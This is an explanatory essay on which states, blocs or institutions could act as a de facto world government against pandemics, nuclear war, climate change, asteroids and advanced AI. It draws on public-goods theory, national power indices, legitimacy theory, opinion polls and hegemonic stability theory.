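# Candidates for a de facto world government: which states or blocs could coordinate responses to existential threats

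## What a de facto world government is and what existential threats demand of it

No authority governs the whole world, but a pandemic, a nuclear war, extreme climate change, an asteroid or AI beyond human control could endanger everyone in it. Responding to any of these threats takes work that national governments do within their own countries. A *de facto* world government is a state, bloc or organisation that in practice does some of that work for the whole world, although it was not legally founded to do so. The candidates include the United States, China, the two acting together, the United Nations, the European Union, coalitions of smaller states, and whoever first builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work people can do.

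The campaign against smallpox illustrates the kind of coordination required. In 1967 the disease still killed between 1.5 and 2 million people, almost all of them in poor countries. Rich countries had eliminated it at home but had to keep vaccinating because a traveller could bring it back. The United States could not end that expense until the virus was gone from every country at once. The economist Scott Barrett reports in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) that outside aid of about $98 million, spread over roughly ten years, produced a benefit of about $1.35 billion a year, $150 million of it for the United States. Even so, the campaign nearly failed. The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN agency that led it, had no power to stop a war that blocked its work, and the campaign may have succeeded only because there was a break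 in Sudan's long civil war.

Any global response requires someone to detect the threat, decide on a response, pay for it, and get others to comply. Against smallpox, surveillance found the cases, and the assembly of WHO's member states made the decisions. The poor countries where the disease persisted paid two-thirds of the cost of eliminating it within their borders, and every government had to comply. Each step can fail while the others work. Detection failed when SARS, a new respiratory disease, broke out in China. The authorities kept it secret, and the international rules of the time required them to report only plague, cholera and yellow fever. Compliance failed under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases. Canada ratified it but exceeded its limit by more than 30 per cent, and had no real incentive to do otherwise.

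### World government, global governance, hegemon

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) defines world government as all humankind united under one common political authority. A full world government would be a world state with the supreme legal power to coerce, which Thomas Hobbes in 1651 considered the mark of a sovereign. No such state exists, and philosophers disagree about whether it would bring peace or tyranny. International relations scholars call the present condition *anarchy* because no authority above states has the power to settle their disputes by force. The term doesn't imply chaos.

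Global governance is much looser than a world government. In *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, Rhodes and Kemp (2024) include treaties, intergovernmental organisations, deals between two states, campaigning groups and networks of scientists. They mapped many such arrangements for eight kinds of hazard but found no central body with the power to coordinate responses to global catastrophes, or even to foresee them.

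A hegemon is a state strong enough to set and uphold the main rules of the international system. The word describes how much power a state has, whereas "de facto world government" describes what an actor does with its power. The political scientist Michael Mandelbaum has claimed that the United States is both. But a hegemon might police trade and ignore pandemics, and WHO coordinated the eradication of smallpox without an army. *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* (Jebari and Adler, 2025) uses the term "world system of governance" for a set of global institutions, not yet in existence, that would make war between states much rarer, settle disputes with accepted authority and make cooperation far easier. It could be anything from a voluntary union to a world state.

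An existential threat is a danger that could kill all of humanity or permanently destroy its prospects. Rhodes and Kemp set a lower threshold for a global catastrophic risk, the loss of at least a tenth of the world's population, and several of the threats here are more likely to meet that threshold than the existential one. Jebari and Adler, for instance, doubt that even a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, with their present arsenals, would cause a nuclear winter severe enough for extinction. The four steps are the same for existential threats and global catastrophic risks.

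### Why states do too little

Protection from existential threats is a global public good, because no country can be excluded from it and one country's benefit does not reduce another's. Each country therefore does best if it leaves the others to contribute, which economists call free-riding. A national government can overcome this problem by taxing people and, if necessary, conscripting them. The United Nations cannot tax, and states join treaties only if they want to.

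How much harm free-riding does depends on how a good's cost compares with what countries gain from it. Suppose a good that is either supplied in full or not at all, such as deflecting an asteroid, costs *C*, and the country that benefits most gains *B*₁. If *B*₁ is greater than *C*, that country has reason to pay the whole cost, and free-riding by the others does no harm. If *C* is greater than *B*₁ but smaller than all the countries' gains combined, everyone would be better off with the good, but no country will supply it alone. The countries then have to agree on how to share the cost, which Barrett thinks they probably will. Smallpox eradication met the first condition, at least for the $98 million in foreign aid, which was less than the benefit to the United States in a single year.

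Countries can cut emissions by a little or a lot, and here the incentive is worse. A country acting alone reduces emissions until cutting the next tonne would cost more than the damage that tonne would do to that country. The world does best if countries keep going until the cost of cutting the next tonne equals the damage it would do to all of them together. If there were ten identical countries, each would count only a tenth of the benefit and stop far too early. If a country cuts further on its own, its dirtiest industries may also move abroad and keep emitting there.

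Punishing free-riders is harder in a treaty with many members. Two countries that share a lake can each credibly threaten to start polluting it again if the other does. In a treaty with a hundred parties, returning to pollution to punish one cheat would mostly hurt the other ninety-nine, so the cheat has little reason to believe the threat. When the United States stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol, the other countries went ahead without it.

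Even a grave danger may not be enough to make states cooperate. *Collective Action to Avoid Catastrophe* (Barrett, 2016) uses simple game theory to show that, under some circumstances, rational players will act in ways that guarantee a catastrophe all of them would rather avoid.

### Barrett's five types

Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) sorts global public goods by what their supply depends on. The research group AI Impacts (2016) reproduces the scheme and applies it to AI.

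A **single best effort** is a good that one capable actor can supply alone. Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, a short commentary, imagines an asteroid due to strike in 25 years and concludes that only technical feasibility would limit the response, since a single country would find it worthwhile to pay the full cost. Anomaly (2009), in a *Book Review* of *Why Cooperate?*, is less sure, because if several countries could do the job, each would prefer that another did it, and this may delay the response.

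A **weakest link** good is only as strong as its least effective contributor. Eradicating a disease is the standard example. The last endemic case of smallpox occurred in Somalia in 1977, and if nobody had isolated the patient and vaccinated his contacts, the whole effort would have failed. Somalia's government collapsed in 1991, and the *Resources* commentary expresses doubt that the world could repeat that success. However, the last country has a strong reason to finish, because its success ends the need for vaccination everywhere, including at home. In such cases, poor countries may need money and doctors, but nobody has to force them to act.

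An **aggregate effort** good depends on the sum of all contributions. Cutting carbon dioxide emissions by a tonne has the same effect wherever it happens, so it matters much more whether large countries take part than small ones. Enforcement is difficult but possible. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricted trade with countries outside it and compensated poor countries for joining. Its task was easier than the Kyoto Protocol's because, as Anomaly points out, cheap substitutes for those chemicals existed.

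**Mutual restraint** means that every actor capable of doing something refrains from it. It needs no financing, but each party has to believe that the others are refraining too. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, although some nuclear-armed states have fought opponents without nuclear weapons. AI Impacts, following Barrett, attributes this to a taboo that grew partly out of a shared understanding of what nuclear war would mean.

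Barrett's last type is **coordination** on a common standard, such as the languages that pilots and air traffic controllers speak. Once enough countries have adopted a standard, the rest want it too, and nobody needs to enforce it.

A body that does well at one of these can do badly at another. Suppose there are ten countries, A to J, and protection from some threat costs $100 billion. The protection is worth $150 billion to A, which is rich, and $20 billion to each of the others. A acts on behalf of all ten.

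- If the threat is an asteroid, A spends 100, gains 150, and everyone is safe.
- If it is a disease, elimination costs 10 in each country. A offers to pay for all of it, but J is in the middle of a civil war and vaccinators can't get in. A has spent 90, the disease survives in J, and all ten countries must go on vaccinating. The saving that justified the campaign never comes.
- If it is pollution, and each country's clean-up delivers a tenth of the benefit, the same failure in J costs only a tenth. (Real emission cuts get dearer as they go on, and A's willingness to pay would run out.)
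- If it is a weapon that all ten have promised not to build, and J expects to gain 200 by being the only one to have it, money is no use. A would pay at most 150 to stop J. Inspectors who catch cheats half the time would deter J only if the penalty cost it more than 400.

A's wealth was enough to deal with the asteroid but almost irrelevant to the weapon. Conversely, an assembly of all ten that acts only by consensus would be a sensible way to bring J into the disease campaign, but a single objection could delay the asteroid mission while A waited for permission.

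### Which threat is of which type

Most threats have one main type, with parts of the response that behave differently.

| Threat | Main type | Other types involved |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | Single best effort: deflecting the object | Mutual restraint: not using deflection technology as a weapon |
| Pandemics, natural and engineered | Weakest link: catching outbreaks and preventing releases everywhere | Single best effort: inventing a vaccine. Mutual restraint: no biological weapons |
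| Nuclear war | Mutual restraint: no use, no new arsenals | Weakest link: securing nuclear materials |
| Extreme climate change | Aggregate effort: cutting emissions | Single best effort: geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet |
| Advanced AI | Mutual restraint and weakest link together | Single best effort: safety research. Coordination: shared tests and incident reports |

A state that can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it. Jebari and Adler cite Carl Sagan's argument that a deflection system would raise the risk of extinction without institutions that states trust. Geoengineering has a similar problem, since a state able to cool the planet alone may do so without consulting others.

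Engineered pandemics differ from natural ones in that some state may want the pathogen. The Soviet Union's weapons programme could produce up to 90 tons of smallpox, the same disease that WHO was trying to eradicate. Terrorism again makes everyone's safety depend on the country with the weakest safeguards, because a release anywhere exposes everyone. Barrett expects countries to spend too little on prevention, which mostly benefits other countries, and more on stockpiling vaccines for themselves.

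### Why AI is hard to place

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) finds three of Barrett's types in AI safety. Developing safety standards together is an aggregate effort, basic monitoring wherever anyone builds or uses AI is a weakest link, and a breakthrough in safety techniques is a single best effort. AI Impacts treats mutual restraint as central, arguing that governments racing towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people in almost every field) would have to refrain from seizing its benefits for themselves.

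Preventing the worst danger, a superintelligence that nobody can control, is a restraint problem and a weakest-link problem at once. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would forbid its parties to develop such a system and deny outsiders the chips that could lead to one, on the ground that a breakout "by anyone, anywhere, cannot be allowed to happen even once". Nuclear restraint has never had to be this complete, since the taboo on using the bomb survived after India, Pakistan and North Korea built it. If the treaty's premise is right, AI restraint cannot allow any exceptions, and a pact among nearly all capable actors could fail as completely as an eradication campaign that leaves smallpox in one country.

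The last country with smallpox gains by eradicating it, but the last country free to build superintelligence may, like J with its weapon, see more to gain as its rivals hold back. The usual remedies also conflict, because governments strengthen a weak link by giving it money, training and technology, but support restraint by keeping dangerous technology out of reach. Blomquist and colleagues note that much safety research also makes AI more capable, so a government that shares it with a country that lags behind may be strengthening a competitor.

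It is unclear how strong the temptation to break out is. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, treats AI development as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by racing whatever the others do, and ranks it above climate change and nuclear weapons on an index of how hard coordination is. The index is a heuristic based on Dasdan's own grading. Dasdan also acknowledges the political scientist Robert Jervis's reading of arms races, in which each state prefers restraint as long as it expects restraint from the others. Which reading fits depends largely on whether governments think they could control a superintelligence. If they think it would escape its builder too, they have no prize to race for and mainly need reassurance. If they think they could control it, they are in J's position. Anomaly criticizes Barrett's book for counting bans on therapeutic cloning as global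 public goods although people disagree about whether such bans are good at all. Calling restraint on AI a global public good is open to the same objection as long as major governments disagree about the danger.

Under either reading, states need verification, a way to check that the others are keeping the agreement. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) tentatively concludes that an agreement built on verification would give the first defector the smallest increase in its chance of winning the race, provided that nobody compromises the checks. A defector would then struggle to build a large lead.

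*The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) calls binding global enforcement unrealistic while states mistrust one another, and recommends starting with willing partners and compatible procedures. That seems right for shared tests and incident reports, where every additional participant helps. It helps less against a danger that a single outsider could cause, and how much less depends on how many actors could build the dangerous system. In 2025, Blomquist and colleagues described this capability as highly concentrated in a small number of countries. This limits how many actors would have to cooperate, but that number would rise if building such systems became cheap.

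## How capacity and legitimacy are measured

A candidate for de facto world government needs capacity, the ability to carry out the four steps of a global response, from detection to compliance. It also needs some legitimacy, or it will have to buy or force every act of cooperation. Political scientists have scored national power for decades, and pollsters ask people in most countries what they think of the great powers. These scores and polls are useful, but they only approximate the capacity and legitimacy a world coordinator would need.

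### Two ways to rank the United States and China

The best-known index of national power is the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), which the political scientist J. David Singer devised in 1963. Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)* gives scores for every state from 1816 to 2022. A state's score is the average of its shares of the world total on six indicators:

CINC = (military spending + military personnel + energy consumption + iron and steel production + urban population + total population) ÷ 6

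In 2007 China scored 19.9 per cent and the United States 14.2 per cent. The gap is wider now. The United States accounted for 33 per cent of world military spending in 2025 and China for 12 per cent, according to SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The other five shares, rounded from public statistics for 2024 and 2025, are roughly as follows:

- Military personnel: United States 6 per cent, China 10
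- Energy consumption: United States 15, China 27
- Iron and steel: United States 4, China 53
- Urban population: United States 6, China 20
- Total population: United States 4, China 17

The averages are about 11 per cent for the United States and 23 per cent for China, a lead of about two to one. Much of that lead comes from steel, without which the averages would be 13 per cent for the United States and 17 per cent for China. The project's own series differ a little from these statistics, for instance in what counts as urban.

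Michael Beckley, another political scientist, thinks that indices of this kind measure the wrong thing. A large population produces a lot, but it also has to be fed, policed and defended, and what it consumes is not available for use abroad. Beckley (2018), in *The power of nations*, argues that standard indicators therefore exaggerate the power of poor, populous countries such as China and India. Beckley would rather measure net resources, meaning what remains after a country has paid these costs, and reports that this predicts the outcomes of wars and disputes between great powers over the past 200 years more accurately. Because nobody has a full set of national accounts going back that far, Beckley uses a shortcut:

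net resources ≈ GDP × GDP per head

GDP measures the size of a country's economy, and GDP per head is a proxy for how efficient the country is. H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled* explains that this includes the efficiency of its armed forces.

SIPRI's figures imply a 2025 GDP of about $30.8 trillion for the United States ($954 billion of military spending at 3.1 per cent of GDP) and $19.8 trillion for China ($336 billion at 1.7 per cent). Their populations are about 347 million and 1.42 billion, so GDP per head is close to $89,000 in the United States and $14,000 in China. Multiplying GDP by GDP per head gives the United States a score about ten times China's.

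Part of that gap reflects exchange rates. Prices are lower in China, and at purchasing power parity, which corrects for this, its economy is worth about $41 trillion. This reduces the American lead to a factor of 2.3. The United States still leads because the formula is equivalent to GDP squared divided by population. China has about four times as many people, so it would need an economy twice the size of America's (the square root of four) to match the American score.

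China leads by two to one on CINC, and the United States leads by between two and ten to one on Beckley's formula. Other measures fall in between. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, gave the United States 80.5 points and China 73.7 in its Asia Power Index for 2025. That index includes a forecast based on Beckley's formula, but the Lowy Institute's *Economic capability 2035* (2026) gives the forecast a weight of only 0.83 per cent. Moyer, Meisel and Matthews (2022), in *Measuring and Forecasting the Rise of China*, built another index with many components and projected it under 29 scenarios. China overtook the United States before 2060 in 26 of them.

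Which states are strong enough to obstruct a global response may matter more than which state is strongest. Lind (2024), in *Back to Bipolarity*, examined the states that historians agree were great powers between 1820 and 1990. Many had only a quarter or a third of the leading state's GDP. The Soviet Union, at its peak, had about 44 per cent of America's, which was enough to occupy American diplomacy and armed forces for decades. China has about 64 per cent even at market exchange rates. Lind concludes that the United States and China are now the only great powers, because India and Russia spend far too little on their armed forces to qualify. If that is right, the United States could stay ahead on Beckley's formula for the rest of the century and still be unable to carry out a global response that China was determined to block.

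### What the indices leave out

Lind notes that scholars disagree about whether power is a set of resources or the ability to produce the outcomes a country wants. Both indices measure resources. Of the four steps in a global response, they mainly reflect a country's ability to pay and, to a lesser degree, its ability to force others to comply. They don't measure detection or decision-making. A country could double its steel output, and so raise its CINC score, without getting any better at detecting a new virus. Neither index counts nuclear warheads, allies or scientists, except to the extent that these show up in budgets and GDP.

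Neither CINC nor Beckley's formula counts AI chips, which is a serious omission. American companies design most of the chips used to train advanced AI, factories in Taiwan make most of them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits. Each of the three can hold up production for everyone else. CINC does give steel a sixth of the total weight. The Netherlands scores less than 4 per cent of the US score on Beckley's formula, although nobody could build the factories that a rival AI industry needs without ASML's machines. If an AI treaty depended on controlling the chip supply, the governments whose consent mattered most would be quite different from those at the top of either ranking.

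Beckley's formula also assumes that somebody can direct the resources it counts. The EU, counted as one state, would score about three and a half times as high as China at market exchange rates. But 27 governments control those resources, and no index of resources can measure how hard it is for them to agree.

The indices also don't measure whether a government will keep its predecessor's promises. According to SIPRI, the United States allocated $127 billion in supplementary defence funds to support for Ukraine between 2022 and 2025, but had disbursed only $65.1 billion by the end of 2025. It allocated no new supplementary funds for military aid to Ukraine that year. American military spending fell by 7.5 per cent in 2025, mainly because the country gave less military aid. This fall, together with higher spending by many other countries, lowered the American share of the world total by 4.3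 percentage points. That reduces the American CINC score by only about 0.7 of a point, but the change mattered much more to Ukraine and to any country deciding whether to rely on an American guarantee against some other danger.

In January 2026 the United States withdrew from 66 international organisations, which did not alter its score on either index. China looks steadier because Xi Jinping has led it since 2013, but his long tenure also means nobody has seen whether a successor would honour his commitments. A response to climate change or advanced AI might have to last for decades, so the durability of a state's commitments may matter more than a few points of GDP, but nobody has a good way to measure it.

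### The right to rule and the belief in it

Legitimacy has two meanings that are easy to confuse. An institution has *normative* legitimacy if it has the right to make rules for others, and *sociological* legitimacy if people believe it has that right. It can have either one without the other. A government that controls the news may persuade its citizens that its rule is rightful when it isn't, and a fair and useful body may be widely distrusted.

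Sociological legitimacy directly affects capacity. People who accept a rule-maker's authority tend to comply even when nobody is checking, so the rule-maker can spend less on inspectors and penalties. Normative legitimacy is an ethical question that cannot be settled by surveys.

Political scientists who study the EU have split legitimacy into three parts. Fritz Scharpf separated *input* legitimacy, which comes from the participation of the people who must live with a decision, from *output* legitimacy, which comes from solving their problems. Vivien Schmidt added *throughput* legitimacy, which comes from a decision-making process in which officials are honest, open and accountable, and listen to those affected.

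Suppose a single country secretly decides to deflect an asteroid and succeeds. Its output legitimacy is excellent because it prevented the impact. But it has no input legitimacy outside its own borders, and secrecy leaves it with very little throughput legitimacy. These shortcomings would probably seem minor afterwards. They would seem more serious if the push were too weak and moved the point of impact from one country to another, because people in the second country would want to know who had made the decision that put them in danger.

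Scharpf thought that input and output could partly compensate for each other, so a body with few elections behind it could still earn acceptance through results. According to Schmidt, throughput works differently, since good procedure won't make up for a bad policy but corruption or secrecy can discredit one that works. Scharpf also argued that people accept being outvoted only if they feel they belong to the same community as the majority. This is already a difficulty for the EU, and the sense of community is weaker still worldwide. A world coordinator would therefore be unusually dependent on results, which are hard to show when success means that a catastrophe doesn't happen.

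The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed a test of normative legitimacy in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006). They wanted standards that people could use without first agreeing on what a just world would look like, and they set out three:

- **Minimal moral acceptability.** The institution must not persist in serious injustices, above all violations of basic human rights.
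- **Comparative benefit.** It must provide benefits that people would not otherwise get, and its right to rule becomes doubtful if a feasible alternative would do much better.
- **Institutional integrity.** Its conduct must roughly match its own stated procedures and goals. Corruption in the UN's Oil-for-Food Programme for Iraq is the kind of failure they had in mind.

Buchanan and Keohane also require the continuing consent of democratic states and enough openness for outsiders to check whether the institution meets the standards. They don't think the consent of states is sufficient, because many governments don't represent their people and weak states often have little choice about joining.

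The test was designed for bodies such as the World Trade Organization, and it fits some candidates for world government badly. A national government can meet the integrity criterion while ignoring everyone abroad, because its stated goal is to serve its own citizens. The comparative benefit criterion is somewhat demanding while there is still time to build a better institution, but it becomes very permissive when the alternative is extinction, since almost any actor that could prevent it would provide an enormous benefit. Moral acceptability and consent are then the main criteria for ruling out a useful tyrant.

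### What people think of the candidates

The United States has become less popular abroad since 2023, and China more popular. *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* (Schulman, Silver and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 42,151 adults in 36 countries, conducted between 8 February and 13 May 2026. In the 20 countries Pew has surveyed every year since 2023, the median share with a favourable view of the United States fell from 58 to 36 per cent, while the median for China rose from 32 to 46 per cent. (Half the countries are above the median and half below.) People viewed the United States more favourably than China in only six of the 36 countries.

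Gallup instead asks whether people approve of a country's leadership. *China Edges Past U.S. in Global Approval Ratings* (Ray, Vigers and Ritter) gives results for more than 130 countries in 2025. Median approval was 36 per cent for China and 31 per cent for the United States, with disapproval at 37 and 48 per cent. In 45 per cent of countries, more people disapproved than approved of each leadership. American ratings have swung with the presidency, from 49 per cent in 2009 to 30 per cent in the first and last years of Donald Trump's first term, while China's have mostly stayed in the low 30s.

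The Democracy Perception Index gives a similar result. Its pollsters questioned 94,146 people in 98 countries between 19 March and 21 April 2026, but the country ratings come from a smaller sample of 46,600, according to Cyprus Mail's *Global perceptions of US fall below Russia under Trump, survey finds* (2026). A country's score is the share of positive answers minus the share of negative ones. Aris (2026), in *Global democracy perception of US collapses, behind Russia and China*, reports +7 for China, −11 for Russia and −16 for the United States, down from +22 two years earlier. Europeans rated both China (−14) and the United States (−35) negatively.

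International bodies are viewed more favourably. In spring 2025, a median of 62 per cent across 25 countries had a favourable view of the EU, according to Pew Research Center. Gubbala's *In several European countries, EU gets more positive ratings today* (2026) also found a median of 62 per cent across seven EU members and the United Kingdom, up from 49 per cent in 2016, based on interviews held between 9 February and 23 April 2026. Within the EU, 58 per cent of people think well of their own country's membership and 12 per cent think badly of it (Jacques Delors Institute, 2026).

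*Many across 37 countries view the UN favorably* (Fagan and Armeli, 2026) reports a median of 55 per cent favourable and 37 per cent unfavourable views of the UN, based on interviews with 45,658 people in 37 countries between 8 February and 13 May 2026. Pew's median for 2025 was 61 per cent favourable, but it covered a different set of 25 countries, so the two medians can't be compared directly. Within individual countries, favourable views have fallen in ten since Pew last asked, including from 80 to 63 per cent in Nigeria, and have risen only in Sri Lanka. In India, 41 per cent offered no opinion.

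None of these questions measures whether people consent to be governed, since a Swede can like the UN without agreeing to obey it. Germany was the most popular of the four powers in Gallup's survey, at 48 per cent, and Switzerland had the best score in the Democracy Perception Index. People may like these countries partly because they don't try to run the world. If so, a popular candidate might lose its popularity by enforcing rules on others.

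Another weakness of the median as a measure of world opinion is that it counts each country equally, so India weighs no more than Sri Lanka. Democracy Without Borders also warns that where the state controls the media, people's favourable ratings of their own democracies may reflect the information they receive. The same caution applies to their views of foreign powers.

Some survey questions come closer to measuring consent. Pew asked people in 17 middle-income countries whether China and the United States were reliable partners to their own country. The median share who said yes was 69 per cent for China and 49 per cent for the United States. In South Africa, 64 per cent thought China took account of the interests of countries like theirs, and 42 per cent thought the United States did. The Democracy Perception Index measured support for a concrete exercise of power, American military bases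 in the respondent's own country. Opponents outnumbered supporters in 86 of 97 countries. Several of those 86 host American bases anyway, because their governments agreed to them.

Ray and colleagues suggest that low approval makes alignment with the United States more politically sensitive for leaders of allied countries. A prime minister might think an American plan for pandemic surveillance is sensible and still find it politically difficult to join. But approval can change within a year or two, so a survey from 2026 is weak evidence about how the public would react to an emergency in 2035.

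### Three ways to count votes

The table shows each candidate's share of world totals, as percentages. The G7 is a group of seven rich democracies: the United States, Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom, Germany, France and Italy. BRICS is a group of ten emerging economies, including Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. The G20 row covers 19 large economies and the whole EU. It leaves out the African Union, which joined in 2023 and would raise the G20's share of population to about 79 per cent. The candidates overlap, so their shares don't add up to 100 per cent.

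| | Population | GDP | Military spending | Nuclear warheads | AI computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4 | 27 | 33 | 42 | 75 |
| China | 17 | 17 | 12 | 5 | 15 |
| EU | 5 | 18 | 16 | 2 | 5 |
| G7 | 10 | 45 | 48 | 46 | over 75 |
| G20 | 61 | 88 | 86 | 97 | over 90 |
| BRICS | 48 | 27 | 23 | 51 | 15 or more |

Population, GDP and military spending are for 2025. The spending figures are SIPRI's, and the GDP shares, at market exchange rates, are calculated mainly from them, so they may be off by a point or two. The warhead shares use estimates for January 2025, which include retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. The computing power figures are the least certain. They come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), a survey that covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total as of March 2025, and companies have built a great deal since.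 Machines are also counted by location, and some have owners elsewhere.

Now suppose that the world had to vote on a response to some threat. The result would depend on how the votes were weighted.

If countries had votes in proportion to their GDP, the United States would have 27 per cent. Together with the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom and Canada, it would have about 54 per cent, while the group represents roughly an eighth of the world's people.

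If each UN member state had one vote, the United States would have one of 193, and any 97 states could outvote the rest. The 97 least populous are home to less than 5 per cent of humanity.

If votes were proportional to population, India and China would together have about 35 per cent. BRICS would be just short of a majority and could reach one by adding Pakistan, though the enlarged group would have little more than a quarter of the world's GDP.

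Each way of counting therefore favours a different group: a rich Western-led alliance, a coalition of small and middling states, or a bloc built around China and India. Existing bodies mix these principles. The Security Council has vetoes, the EU uses double majorities, and Intelsat, a satellite organisation, once weighted votes by investment. Counting by population looks the most democratic, but less so if governments cast the votes, because the Communist Party would then decide how to use China's 1.4 billion. V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) finds that 41 per cent of the world's people live in countries that are becoming more autocratic, so a government's vote is an increasingly doubtful guide to what its people want.

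Each way of counting also leaves some of the actors a response needs with little or no power. A majority of small states could vote for an asteroid mission that none of them could launch. Votes weighted by GDP would give almost no say to some of the countries where a disease had to be eradicated. An agreement not to build a dangerous kind of AI would need the consent of whoever had the chips, but none of the three methods takes chips into account.

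The actors with capacity also have an option that the others lack, which is to withdraw their resources. The United States was responsible for 22 per cent of the UN's regular budget in 2025, according to Pew Research Center's *United Nations seen favorably by many across 25 countries*, but had one vote in the General Assembly, the same as Tuvalu. A country that pays so much and can so easily be outvoted may decide to stop paying. If the other members give it more votes to keep it in, they have to explain to most of the world's people why those people should count for less.

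## The United States as supplier of world order

Since 1945 the United States has paid for more of the world's common protection than any other country. Its navy patrols the main sea lanes, its central bank lends dollars to other central banks in a crisis, and its telescopes find most near-Earth asteroids. Since 2025 it has given up much of this work. Hegemonic stability theory, which economists and political scientists developed in the 1970s, is the best-known explanation of why a dominant state would pay for things that benefit everyone and what happens when it stops.

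### Why a dominant state would pay

The theory began with Charles Kindleberger, an economist who had helped plan American aid to Europe after the Second World War. In his 1973 history of the Great Depression, Kindleberger blamed the slump's depth and length on a lack of leadership. Britain, which had looked after the world economy before 1914, no longer had the means to do so, and the United States was able but unwilling to take over. Cohen (2008), in *A Really Big Question*, lists the three jobs that Kindleberger gave a leader: keeping its own market open to imports, lending long-term when the world economy is weak, and providing emergency finance in a crisis. Smaller countries would benefit whether or not they helped, so Kindleberger expected the leader to carry more than its share of the cost.

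In 1965, the economist Mancur Olson worked out when it would be rational for one country to supply a public good alone. Suppose the good is worth 100 to the world and costs 20. A country that receives 25 per cent of the benefit gains 25, pays 20, and comes out 5 ahead even if nobody else contributes. If its share falls to 15 per cent, it would pay 20 to gain 15, so it doesn't. The world then goes without a good worth 100 that costs 20, because no single country gets enough of the benefit to pay for it alone.

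Olson's condition also explains why large countries complain about small ones. In the first case, one country bears the whole cost and gets a quarter of the benefit. Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, found a milder form of this imbalance in NATO and UN figures, where the larger members paid more than their proportional share and the total was still too small.

The political scientist Robert Gilpin described a more self-interested leader than Kindleberger's, which is something like a public benefactor. Gilpin's leader sets up the rules of the world economy to suit itself, and others may benefit as a by-product. It may also threaten countries that won't contribute, for instance by saying it will cut off trade. Rising powers try to change the rules once they expect to gain more from doing so than they would lose.

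### Whether a few states could do it instead

By Olson's arithmetic, more than one country can share the job. Suppose the good costs 20 and yields a total benefit of 100, of which two countries each receive 15 per cent. Neither will pay 20 alone, but if each pays 10 on condition that the other does too, each gains 5. Neither can safely drop out, because the other would then stop paying and both would lose the good. If a third country with 15 per cent joined, each would pay only about 6.7, but the arrangement would be less stable, because any one of them could leave knowing that the other two would still be better off continuing.

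Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, concluded that leadership by one state is only a special case of cooperation. Snidal also argued that the decline of a dominant power could leave the world better off and the burden more fairly shared, as when one country used to contribute 20 and two now contribute 10 each. Hovi and Rasch (1986), in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, agreed that cooperation could survive the decline, but they thought Snidal's argument for this was unsound and offered a different model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* explains that a small group still can't punish outsiders who contribute nothing by withholding the good, because its members would be withholding it from themselves.

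Robert Keohane, who named hegemonic stability theory but did not accept it, argued in *After Hegemony* (1984) that international rules are easier to maintain than to create. A dominant state may be needed to set them up, but they can outlast its dominance once governments find them useful and expect others to follow them. This is encouraging for existing rules, such as those on trade and nuclear testing, but less so for advanced AI, where few international rules exist and somebody would have to do the harder job of creating them.

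A dominant state may also be better at bearing the costs of order than at enforcing its rules. Eichengreen (1987), in *Hegemonic Stability Theories of the International Monetary System*, shows this with a model of two countries on the gold standard, in which countries of equal size keep the rules better than a large and a small one. Suppose a country that devalues takes 5 of output from the other, and each devaluation disrupts the monetary system at a total cost of 20, shared in proportion to the countries' size. If they are equal, devaluing gains a country 5 and costs it 10, so neither does it. If one has 10 per cent of the total output and the other 90, the small one gains 5 and loses only 2. The large one could win back the 5 by devaluing in return, but the extra disruption would cost it 18, so it tolerates the cheating.

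The historical record supports hegemonic stability theory only in part. Eichengreen found that negotiation between governments mattered greatly even when Britain or the United States was dominant, and that acting as the stabiliser tended to weaken a country's ability to continue in that role. When Stephen Krasner tested the theory on trade, it explained only three of the six periods between 1820 and the 1970s. Eichengreen (1996), in *Hegemonic Stability Theory and Economic Analysis*, points out that Kindleberger had meant to explain a single episode, and that others turned his explanation into a law.

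The theory's supporters also expected the American share of world output, which had fallen from a third in 1950 to under a quarter in 1975, to keep falling. Instead it levelled off in the 1980s, and in 2025 it was about 27 per cent. By Olson's condition, the United States should be about as willing to pay for global public goods as it was in the 1970s. If it has become less willing, the reason must be something other than its size. Observatorio Global UDLAP's *The ‘reverse Kindleberger Trap’* says that China has ambitions but can't yet stabilise the world's finances, while the United States still can but may not want to. This is close to Kindleberger's description of 1929.

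### Goliath and its critics

Michael Mandelbaum took the argument furthest in his 2005 book *The Case for Goliath*, whose subtitle says that America "acts as the world's government". He meant that the United States supplies the world with services that governments supply at home, not that anyone had elected it or had to obey it.

*Power for Good* (2006), foreign policy writer Max Boot's Washington Examiner review of a book by Mandelbaum, lists ten services the United States provides to the world. Five concern security: troops in Europe who reassure its governments about one another, efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, the fight against terrorism (in which Mandelbaum included the invasion of Iraq), humanitarian interventions such as in Bosnia and Kosovo, and attempts to build working governments in countries such as Haiti and Afghanistan. The other five are economic. The United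 States protects shipping, guards the flow of oil from the Middle East, provides the world's main currency and emergency loans, promotes trade agreements, and buys enormous quantities of other countries' exports.

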